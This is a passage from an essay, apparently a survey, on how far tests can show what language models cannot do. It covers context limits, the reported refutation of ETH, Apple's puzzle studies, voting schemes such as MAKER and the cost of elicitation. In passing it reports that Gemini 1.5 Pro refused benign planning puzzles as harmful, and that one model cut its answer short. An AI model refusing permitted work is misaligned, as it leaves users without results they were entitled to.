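In the results above, different problems may require different weights. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved by construction that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program, which the transformer carries out in its chain of thought.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved a similar result for a commercial model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They let the model work on a string of unlimited length through a moving window. At each step, the model read the symbols at the front of the string and produced new symbols, which were added to the end. Such a system needs only 2,027 rewriting rules to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The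 researchers found a single prompt with which the model applied all of these rules correctly when it always chose the most probable token.

In this unusual case, a finite test supports a claim about infinitely many inputs, because the whole computation consists of 2,027 kinds of step and the researchers checked them all. The conclusion holds only if the model always produces the same output for the same input and the decoding procedure keeps a string that may be far longer than the context window.

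Suppose someone writes a sorting program for this system and the model sorts any list correctly. If the background conditions in Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability are allowed to include the program, the model can sort. But then it can also solve every other problem for which someone can write a program, so we can reject, without running any tests, the claim that there is a class of such problems it cannot solve under *any* setup.

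That makes "able" too weak for most purposes. The experiment shows that the model can follow 2,027 simple rules, but the person who wrote the program supplied the sorting method. This success is irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether a model could work out a method alone. A claim of inability should therefore specify how much help the setup may contain. For example, a test could refute the claim "M cannot sort long lists unless the prompt gives it an algorithm."

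### Why every real model fails on large instances

Without a moving window, the opposite problem arises, because any fixed window is too small for some instances of every class whose instances grow without limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window. A list of 300,000 numbers does not fit, so a model with that window cannot sort it in a single context. A laptop's memory is also finite, but nobody concludes from this that laptops cannot sort.

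The circuit classes also do not distinguish between problems when the window is fixed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about 10^1,280,000 inputs fill a window of 256,000. That number is finite, so in principle a table could list the right answer to each input, and a circuit of fixed depth could look it up. Every yes-or-no problem is therefore in AC0 once the inputs have a maximum length. The theorems concern unlimited n, so they do not by themselves give the size at which a particular model will start to fail.

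A model can solve every computable problem if the decoding procedure and the prompt are unrestricted, but it cannot solve any infinite class if its context window is fixed. Neither fact distinguishes a good model from a bad one. An informative claim gives the size of the instances and the number of tokens the model may use. For example, a tester might claim that M, without tools, correctly sorts fewer than 95% of random lists of 1,000 numbers when limited to 20,000 tokens. The theorem of Bavandpour and colleagues also has this form, because it gives the length of the chain of thought below which a certain kind of transformer cannot compute parity.

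### The hypothesis that fell in October 2026

Some published limits concern the time needed to run a transformer, not the problems it can solve. Attention compares all pairs of positions, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the work. Several theorems show that attention cannot be computed much faster if a certain hypothesis about satisfiability is true.

According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables in the worst case. The strong version (SETH) is about k-SAT, in which each clause offers up to k alternatives. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm can solve k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, so for large k, no algorithm would be much faster than trying all 2^n assignments.

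Both are false. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT for any fixed k in 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))) steps, up to a polynomial factor. The exponent is n multiplied by a quantity that shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below cn for every positive c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. No such method was known beforehand, so nobody could have supplied it in a prompt.

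Three well-known theorems on attention lost their stated support:

- Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, assumed SETH to prove that computing attention takes essentially quadratic time, even approximately.
- Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, found a fast approximation for the case in which the numbers in the vectors are small. They assumed SETH to prove that none exists once the numbers pass a certain size.
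- Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, proved that a transformer can perform certain document-comparison tasks that no substantially faster design can, under SETH or a related conjecture.

The related conjecture is about the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of N vectors of 0s and 1s, the problem is to decide whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second have no 1s in the same position. Trying all pairs takes about N² comparisons. The conjecture is that no algorithm can solve the problem in N^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0, even when the vectors have only c log N coordinates for a suitable constant c.

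This conjecture follows from SETH through a translation from satisfiability. The translation splits the n variables of a formula into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible assignments. It turns each assignment to a half into a vector with one coordinate per clause, which is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Two vectors from different halves are orthogonal exactly when their assignments together satisfy every clause. With N = 2^(n/2) vectors per half, an algorithm that found an orthogonal pair in N^(2−ε) steps would solve the formula in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, which would contradict SETH.

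A second translation turns the problem of finding orthogonal vectors into an attention computation. In a simplified version, each vector q from the first list attends to all N vectors k in the second. The attention score is −C times the number of places where q and k both have a 1, and an added reference position has score 0. Softmax gives each position a weight proportional to e^score. If some k is orthogonal to q, it gets as much weight as the reference, which then has at most half of the total. If no k is orthogonal to q and C is at least ln(2N), the N vectors together have at most half the reference's weight, so the reference has at least two thirds of the total. A fast method of computing attention for all the vectors would therefore find orthogonal pairs quickly.

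Both translations remain valid after the refutation. The first no longer provides evidence, since faster algorithms for k-SAT do exist. The second still means that fast attention would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which Chukhin says is still open. All three attention theorems can therefore assume that conjecture instead of SETH. Alman and Song's theorem needs another step, because their proof starts from a problem about finding approximate nearest neighbours. Chen and Williams had already proved in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors* (2018) that a problem of this kind and the orthogonal vectors problem are equally hard.

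Other substitutes fit less well. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a hypothesis from 1990, which is equivalent to saying that 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. Many results that assumed ETH still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents. But it does not rule out algorithms much faster than 2^((1−ε)n), so it cannot support a claim that attention needs quadratic time. They also mention an open hypothesis about formulas whose clauses may have any length. That hypothesis makes orthogonal vectors hard through the first translation, but only for vectors with more coordinates than Alman and Song's theorem allows.

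Chukhin proved a version of the orthogonal vectors conjecture for circuits of fixed depth, but a fast algorithm need not take that form. The other evidence for the conjecture is largely that people have looked for a substantially faster algorithm without finding one. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), published notes from two years earlier that gave the same reason for believing ETH and two similar conjectures. The reason is described there as "not mathematical evidence" but worth mentioning. All three conjectures were refuted within a month. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the two besides ETH. One of these held that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes essentially n² steps, and the new algorithm takes about n^1.9992.

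Researchers had, in effect, concluded from decades of failed attempts that no algorithm could succeed. Concluding from failed prompts that a model cannot solve a problem has the same weakness, and usually rests on far fewer attempts.

The refutation changes very little in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. ETH is a statement about unlimited n, so it can be false even if no instance of practical size becomes easier to solve. The TC0 limits, the results on chains of thought and the theorem of Chen, Peng and Wu did not assume ETH or SETH, so the refutation does not affect them.

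### What training finds

A proof that no weights can solve a problem applies to every trained model of the kind the proof covers. A proof that suitable weights exist is less useful for building a working model, because training may not find them.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proved that transformers whose output depends on many parts of the input, as it does for parity, occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. As inputs grow longer, small changes to the weights destroy the solution. Training therefore favours functions that are less sensitive to single bits, and models that learn parity on short strings tend to fail on longer ones. Ordinary training is unlikely to reach the parity solution that Chiang and Cholak constructed by hand.

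The form of the training data can change how hard a problem is to learn. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that had to learn the parity of an unknown selection of k bits. Without training on intermediate results, methods that adjust weights step by step need a great many steps. When the training data included the intermediate parities, and each parity was computed from the correct earlier ones, a single update was enough. The model is simplified, but the difference comes entirely from the training.

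Arithmetic was once a standard example of what neural networks could not do. Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that machine learning seemed to fail at simple tasks such as multiplying large numbers. Multiplication is in TC0, and according to the survey, transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with n. The circuit limits therefore could not explain the failures Fortnow described. Testing trained models cannot by itself show whether a failure comes from the design or the training, and researchers had already confused the two when convolutional networks failed to recognise identical shapes.

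## The 2025 puzzle experiments and the limits on tokens and attempts

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), the best-known recent attempt to infer a general limit from failed tests. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, made the puzzles larger step by step, and found that accuracy eventually dropped to zero. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics soon replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers longer than the models could write. Both objections are correct for the largest puzzles, but the models had already failed on smaller ones, which had solutions well within the models' length limit.

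### The four puzzles

- In Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes lie on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours. The solver must swap the two groups. A checker may slide forward into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other colour.
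- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for two or three pairs, and three people for more.
- In Blocks World, n lettered blocks stand in two stacks. The solver must build a single stack in a given order, moving only top blocks.

The solutions get longer at different rates as n increases. Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, because the solver has to move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller disks back on top of it. Checker Jumping takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, and in the other two puzzles the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to n.

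Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with similar models that do not write a long chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and no model had tools. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times. A simulator carried out the moves in each answer, which counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

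Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks, so the choice of instances can't bias the result within one size, as it could in the Alice puzzle. Twenty-five failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 11.3% in the researchers' setup.

### What happened as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest ones, both kinds scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, most failed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve.

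The chain of thought at first grew longer as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, it became shorter again, although the models were mostly well below the token limit. It shortened most in o3-mini and less in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a "fundamental scaling limitation". The shortening also means that the tests provide little evidence about what the models can do with 64,000 tokens. If a model stops after 10,000, its failure shows what it can do with 10,000. Somebody would have to get it to use the rest before drawing a conclusion about the full budget.

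In a further experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a solution method into the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models still failed at about the same sizes. The researchers found this surprising, because following a method should take much less computation than finding one. The result is striking for Tower of Hanoi, where the method was the standard recursive one. The Checker Jumping method, however, was a program that tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends. Carrying it out step by step means doing the entire search, so it saved the models very little work.

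The paper lists three limitations. The puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning, the researchers could not examine the internal workings of most of the models, and exact checking of every step may be impossible in less structured fields. The researchers also warn against comparing puzzles by solution length, because a model may have seen far fewer examples of one puzzle than of another in training.

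### Puzzles that nobody can solve

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had scored every answer to these puzzles as a failure. Any solver would have failed them, so those scores give no information about language models.

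*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. If the boat holds at least four people, any number of pairs can cross. If it holds three, at most five pairs can cross, and if it holds two, at most three can. The Apple researchers could also have found the problem by computer. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat is on one of two banks, so there are at most 2^13 = 8,192 arrangements, and a short program can search them all.

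Lawsen found another mismatch in Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any correct one, so the prompt set a harder problem than the one the researchers scored. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), while known methods find nearly shortest ones in linear time. The prompt in the revised version of the paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

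The revised version also leaves out River Crossing with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this does not affect their main finding, because most models had already failed at three pairs. That is true of the models they tested. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, ten times each. It had little difficulty with a two-person boat, even though the earlier models had failed at three pairs with a boat that size. It also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, but it had trouble with four pairs and a three-person boat, and even more trouble with five pairs.

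With a boat that holds four people, the same simple routine works for five pairs or a hundred. One pair takes another pair across, comes back, and fetches the next. Every actor always stays beside their own agent, so nobody can break the rule. For a hundred pairs, this takes 99 crossings and 98 returns, or 197 moves. The success shows that Gemini could find such a routine and repeat it without error, which is more than the Apple results suggested. It is weak evidence about planning in tighter puzzles, where no such routine is available and the same model did much worse.

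### Whether the answer fits

Lawsen's other main objection concerns the length of the answers. In the format the prompt required, one Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. The 255 moves for 8 disks need 2,550 tokens, and the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need 81,910, which is more than the limit of 64,000. The models were certain to fail at 13 disks or more whatever their ability, and the revised paper omits those sizes.

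The token limit may explain failures with twelve disks. One complete list of moves takes 40,950 tokens and would fit, but the prompt told models to include complete lists in their thinking as well as in the final answer, and two copies would not fit. With eight disks, 25 copies would fit, so the token limit cannot explain failures at that size. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before reaching the limit.

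Lawsen attributes the failures at the smaller sizes to models cutting their answers short. Someone who repeated the experiment posted an output in which a model described the pattern and added "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a tester would discard that answer because it is not an attempt to write the full list. But a model that only stopped early would leave a list that was correct but incomplete. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal or otherwise wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, so many of these answers contained real errors.

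Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the length of the answers explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached, and repeated this with 3 to 10 disks. No single answer had to be long, yet the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The results were worse when two copies of the model took turns and were shown each other's moves, with problems starting at four disks. The two copies mostly made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

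Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the failures come partly from "cognition limitations" and not just from limits on output. They are right that short answers did not help, but success still required a long series of correct moves, and that alone can make accuracy fall steeply.

### Small errors over many moves

Suppose a solver gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot correct a mistake. Its chance of completing L moves is p^L. For Tower of Hanoi this gives the following chances of success:

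| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. A solver that makes one mistake in 100 moves therefore usually succeeds with five disks and almost always fails with nine, which looks like a collapse on a graph even though its accuracy on each move is unchanged.

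The shape of such a graph therefore cannot show whether a model reasons. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually and that an abrupt drop would indicate pattern matching. Yet they also give the formula p^L and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. A solver that follows the right algorithm but occasionally makes a mistake would fail their test of genuine reasoning.

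A constant error rate does not fully explain the Apple results. If the rate were constant, the first mistake would come after about the same number of moves regardless of the number of disks. A typical first mistake around move 40 corresponds to an error rate of roughly 2% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, so its error rate per move must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

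Shojaee and colleagues also report that the first mistake sometimes came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. In single runs this could easily be chance, because the standard deviation of the first random error's position is about as large as its mean. A consistent difference across 25 runs would need another explanation, such as the models working through fewer of the moves in their chain of thought as the puzzles grew.

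The revised paper checks whether random sampling causes the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always takes its most probable token. R1 still failed, at eight disks. With sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk runs and none at nine. This rules out sampling noise as the main cause, but not an accumulation of errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong. In Blocks World, R1 failed with four blocks at temperature zero but solved the same puzzle 44.1% of the time with sampling. Testing only at temperature zero would therefore have shown a collapse at a size the model could often handle.

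### A million moves, one at a time

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) accepted that models make occasional mistakes and built a system, MAKER, to correct them. MAKER solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model.

In MAKER, an ordinary computer program makes a new request to the model for every move. The request contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the program puts into the next request. The context window contains no earlier moves.

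A very simple strategy works for an even number of disks. The solver alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg (from the third peg, it goes back to the first) and making the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The current position and the previous move are enough to determine the next move.

The program asks for each move several times and accepts the first answer that is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree on the same wrong move, which is the worst case. The chance that the right move wins is then

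*p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)*

This is because each series of votes that the right move wins can be paired with one that the wrong move wins, by swapping the right and wrong votes. The first series has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as the second. This holds for every pair, so the right move is also (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win overall as the wrong move.

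For p = 0.99 and no voting, the chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves would be about 1 in 10^4577. With voting and k = 3, the odds in favour of the right move are 99³ to 1, so the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, and the chance of getting through all the moves is 34%. With k = 4, the odds are about 96 million to 1, and the chance rises to 98.9%. Raising k from 3 to 4 takes about one more vote per move.

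gpt-4.1-mini made about one error in 1,000 moves, so a margin of three votes was enough. The assumption that votes were independent held fairly well. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves received more wrong votes than chance would explain, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The program also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong.

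In the MAKER experiments, Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate on single moves hardly changed as they added disks. This suggests that the error rate in the Apple study rose with puzzle size because the models had to work through the whole puzzle in one text, not because individual moves became harder. The comparison is imperfect, since the models differed and MAKER always supplied the strategy. But a supplied method had not helped the models in the Apple study, while a cheaper model followed one through a million moves when it had to make only one move at a time.

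### Where voting on single moves fails

Voting works only if the model is right more often than wrong on every move. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) showed that this condition fails in Checker Jumping, even with a good strategy in the prompt. The experiments asked for one move at a time and used the same kind of voting as MAKER. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 checkers of each colour but in only 16% with 12, although that version takes just 168 moves.

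The model made almost no errors on most of these moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On those few, voting lowers the chance of choosing the right move. If p = 0.4, the formula gives the right move a 23% chance of winning with k = 3, and less than 2% with k = 10. Once the system has accepted a wrong position, every later request starts from it, and nothing in the request shows that it is wrong.

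Most of the errors were in copying rather than planning. The model chose a legal, correct move and then miscopied the row of checkers. In a long run of identical letters, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Hanoi disks have different numbers, which makes a position easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but leave that experiment to future work. They also found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so these moves are not simply hard in themselves.

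Their own method, LEAD, gives the model some of its context back. It first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the replies match. If they differ, the model writes out eight moves in a row, sometimes starting from the current position and sometimes from the one before. LEAD discards any series that contradicts the moves already accepted, then takes a vote on the disputed move. With this method, o4-mini solved 56% of runs with 12 checkers and 76% with 13. GPT-5.2 solved all runs with 13 to 16 checkers and 80% with 17, although the researchers had set it to low reasoning effort.

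With 13 checkers, o4-mini used about seven million tokens for each 195-move solution, compared with about 1.5 million for plain voting. A test with a limit of 64,000 tokens could not have shown that o4-mini was able to solve a puzzle of this size.

### The model or the system around it

In MAKER, gpt-4.1-mini and the program around it solved the 20-disk puzzle together. The model made single moves very reliably when it had a strategy, while the program kept track of the position, counted the votes and decided when to go on. This does not show that the model can solve the puzzle in one answer, which would need a list of moves more than ten million tokens long.

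Whether the model "can" solve the puzzle depends on how much help the setup is allowed to include, as with the sorting program in the prompt. The model can solve it with MAKER's program and a budget of several million requests, but not in a single answer without outside help. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution* (carrying out a plan) from *insight* (finding one), and they claim success only for execution.

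Lawsen made a much simpler change to the setup by asking several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Listing every move would have taken about 328,000. Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable estimate, but the claim that these models can often write such a program is not very controversial.

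Shojaee and colleagues object that we can't learn whether a model can reason from a program it writes, because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in its training data. They compare tools to software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. This is a good reason to test models without tools, but the results don't show what a model can do with tools, which is what most users and most safety assessments need to know.

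They also ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out a series of steps could be expected to write complex code. The two abilities turn out to be quite separate. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses a task where a model must find the next term of a hidden formula from the earlier terms and 32 examples. The model must first work out what the known terms contribute to each example. The sums work like parity, so one mistake reverses the result. The researchers generated the formulas at random, so a model is very unlikely to have seen them before.

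With 15 known terms and no tools, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 was right 10 times out of 10 and Claude Opus 4.8 was right 6 times. With 127 known terms, each was right 3 times out of 100. When the models could write and run code, both nearly always wrote a program that did the calculation correctly. Sol was right 50 times out of 50 and Opus was right 49 times.

Koplow and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from running the code or only from writing it. They let two small Qwen models solve one step with code, then switched off code execution so that the models had to carry out the method themselves. The working program was still in the context window, but accuracy on the next step fell to about chance, even after three opportunities to revise the answer.

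### Attempts as a resource

A tester can also spend a budget on repeated attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. This helps only if there is a way to check the answers, such as the simulator for these puzzles. Only about three of the 300 answers will be correct, so without a check, a vote among them will probably pick a wrong one.

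The formula applies to a single instance. Suppose a model solves half the instances of a class with probability 2% and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 1%, the same as before, but with 300 attempts per instance it solves only about half of the instances. The average does not distinguish the two cases, so pass@k has to be estimated from repeated attempts at each instance.

Repetition is also inefficient for long tasks if people can check only the finished answer. With 99% accuracy per move, a solver would need about 87,000 complete attempts for a 95% chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle. With the same accuracy, the solver would need about 1,033 moves on average if a checker tested each move and had it repeat only the wrong ones.

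Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding a base model for answers that a program can confirm as correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare base models with the reasoning models made from them. The reasoning models do better on a single attempt, but the base models catch up as the number of attempts, k, grows. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models already contained all the reasoning paths and that the training makes those paths more likely to appear. If so, a base model's low score on one attempt is weak evidence about what it can produce.

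Results at high values of k can be misleading, because lucky guesses also count. Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Like UNIFORM, which picks its tokens at random, a program that guessed these answers at random would have no mathematical ability. It would still have a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts.

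A correct list of 31 Tower of Hanoi moves is much harder to guess, and the comparison gave a different result on such puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts the same total number of tokens, so the ordinary models could make more attempts. On MATH-500, a set of standard math problems, pass@k was about the same for both. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models kept a higher pass@k. At least for those sizes, more attempts did not make up for the lack of reasoning training, although no finite k can show that an ordinary model would never catch up.

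According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. The paper tests several explanations on hard competition problems, and its subtitle describes what the training contributes as "a few decisions the base model would not make". If a solution depends on one early decision that a base model is unlikely to make, the model can fail nearly every attempt.

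### The puzzles and newer models

Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, among them Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. These models also did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell quickly, often by more than 50%, as the puzzles grew. Longer chains of thought did not reliably help. The researchers accepted only completely correct solutions, so accumulating errors would produce much the same pattern.

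In Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle, newer models no longer show the sudden drop in reasoning effort that Apple reported. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed on these tasks. Gemini 3.0 Pro's chain of thought grew in proportion to the number of steps, as expected if the model uses the text as working memory. Performance stayed high when the researchers disguised the task, so the model was probably not just recognising a familiar puzzle.

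In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that Apple's results were wrong and came from a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, but gave no scores. In the same article, Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, attributed the results to an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model's training has prepared it to follow. This limit seems to be higher in newer models, though the increase is uneven.

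Bubeck may well be right about the puzzle sizes in the Apple study, but the results of Koplow and colleagues favour Kambhampati's view that some limit remains when models work without tools. Sol 5.6 is newer than GPT-5.5, but its accuracy still fell from 10 out of 10 to 3 out of 100 when the calculation became longer.

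## Prompts, settings and models that a study leaves out

Researchers try only a small share of the setups and models that a claim of inability covers, because they must pay for every run, can use only the models that companies give them access to, and often wait months for their results to be published. Newer models have since solved many, but not all, of the problems that earlier models were reported to fail.

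### What wider coverage costs

Suppose a research group tests 5 models with 10 prompts and 4 combinations of settings. It uses 200 instances and runs each one 10 times for each setup, because the answers vary. That makes 5 × 10 × 4 × 200 × 10 = 400,000 runs. Testing every setup with and without tools, and at two levels of reasoning effort instead of one, would quadruple this to 1.6 million runs, which would still cover only 10 prompts.

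The cost depends mainly on the model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview on PlanBench, their benchmark of planning puzzles, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024). They paid $42.12 per 100 instances, compared with $0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those prices, 400,000 runs would cost about $168,000 with o1-preview and $1,760 with Claude. They spent $1,897.55 on the o1 experiments in less than a week, which would pay for about 1% of the 400,000 runs with o1-preview.

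Valmeekam and colleagues also could not control how long o1-preview reasoned. They suspected that the early version had a cap on its reasoning, which may have lowered its scores. They have no results for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one set of puzzles because the model refused to answer on the grounds that a reply would be harmful.

When a group can't do every run, cutting repeats only makes a score less precise, but leaving out prompts or models weakens a claim that language models can't solve a class of problems.

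### How much the setup matters

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, settings or further training. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much some of these choices matter. They tested nine small reasoning models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on three sets of math problems.

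| What they changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, which fixes the random choices in a run | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15% |
| Top-p, a setting that cuts off unlikely tokens | Up to 8% |
| Computers used for the test | Up to 8% |
| Evaluation software | 22.2% or 17.7% for one model, no difference for another |

Scores also fell when the researchers cut off long answers or left out the chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply).

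Much of the variation between seeds comes from the small size of the tests. The 2024 AIME, for example, has only 30 problems. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each, luck alone would give its score a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests of this size.

A difference of 15 points can change which of two similar models scores higher, but it cannot raise a score from near zero to 95%. Adding tools or using a different model can. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5.4 on PlanBench's "Mystery" puzzles, which are block-stacking problems with the usual words replaced by unrelated ones. The model solved 33.3% of them without tools, and all of them when it worked within a system that translated each problem into a formal language and passed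 it to an ordinary planning program. On disguised logistics problems, its score rose from 7.3% to 100%.

As with MAKER, the success belongs to the whole system, since the planning program found the plans. But Gemini-3-flash solved 97.0% of the Mystery puzzles and 97.5% of the logistics problems without tools. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.4 without tools might have concluded that language models cannot plan without the familiar words.

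Adding tools does not always help. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Gemini-2.5-flash solved 78% of the hard instances on its own but only 20% with the planning system. A tester who assumed the most elaborate setup was the best would have underestimated this model.

Scoring can matter as much as the setup. On a trip-planning test, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% and Gemini-3-flash 98.4%. The answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure. If GPT-5.4 did the same, many of its failures may come from counting days differently rather than from poor planning. The researchers used another language model to grade the answers, and when it graded the same answers three times, the scores for one test differed by up to 12 points.

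Safety organisations have studied the same problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR found that differences in elicitation had a much larger effect than differences between model versions on some agentic tasks. The paper also cites the UK AI Security Institute for the view that a benchmark result describes performance at only one point in time.

Small losses compound, as errors do over many moves. If nine independent shortfalls each preserve 90% of performance, 39% remains. In Gringras and Salahshoor's illustrative example for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, a score of 80.8% falls to 9.9% in nine steps. Six of the steps are estimates, and the three measured ones also involve a change of model.

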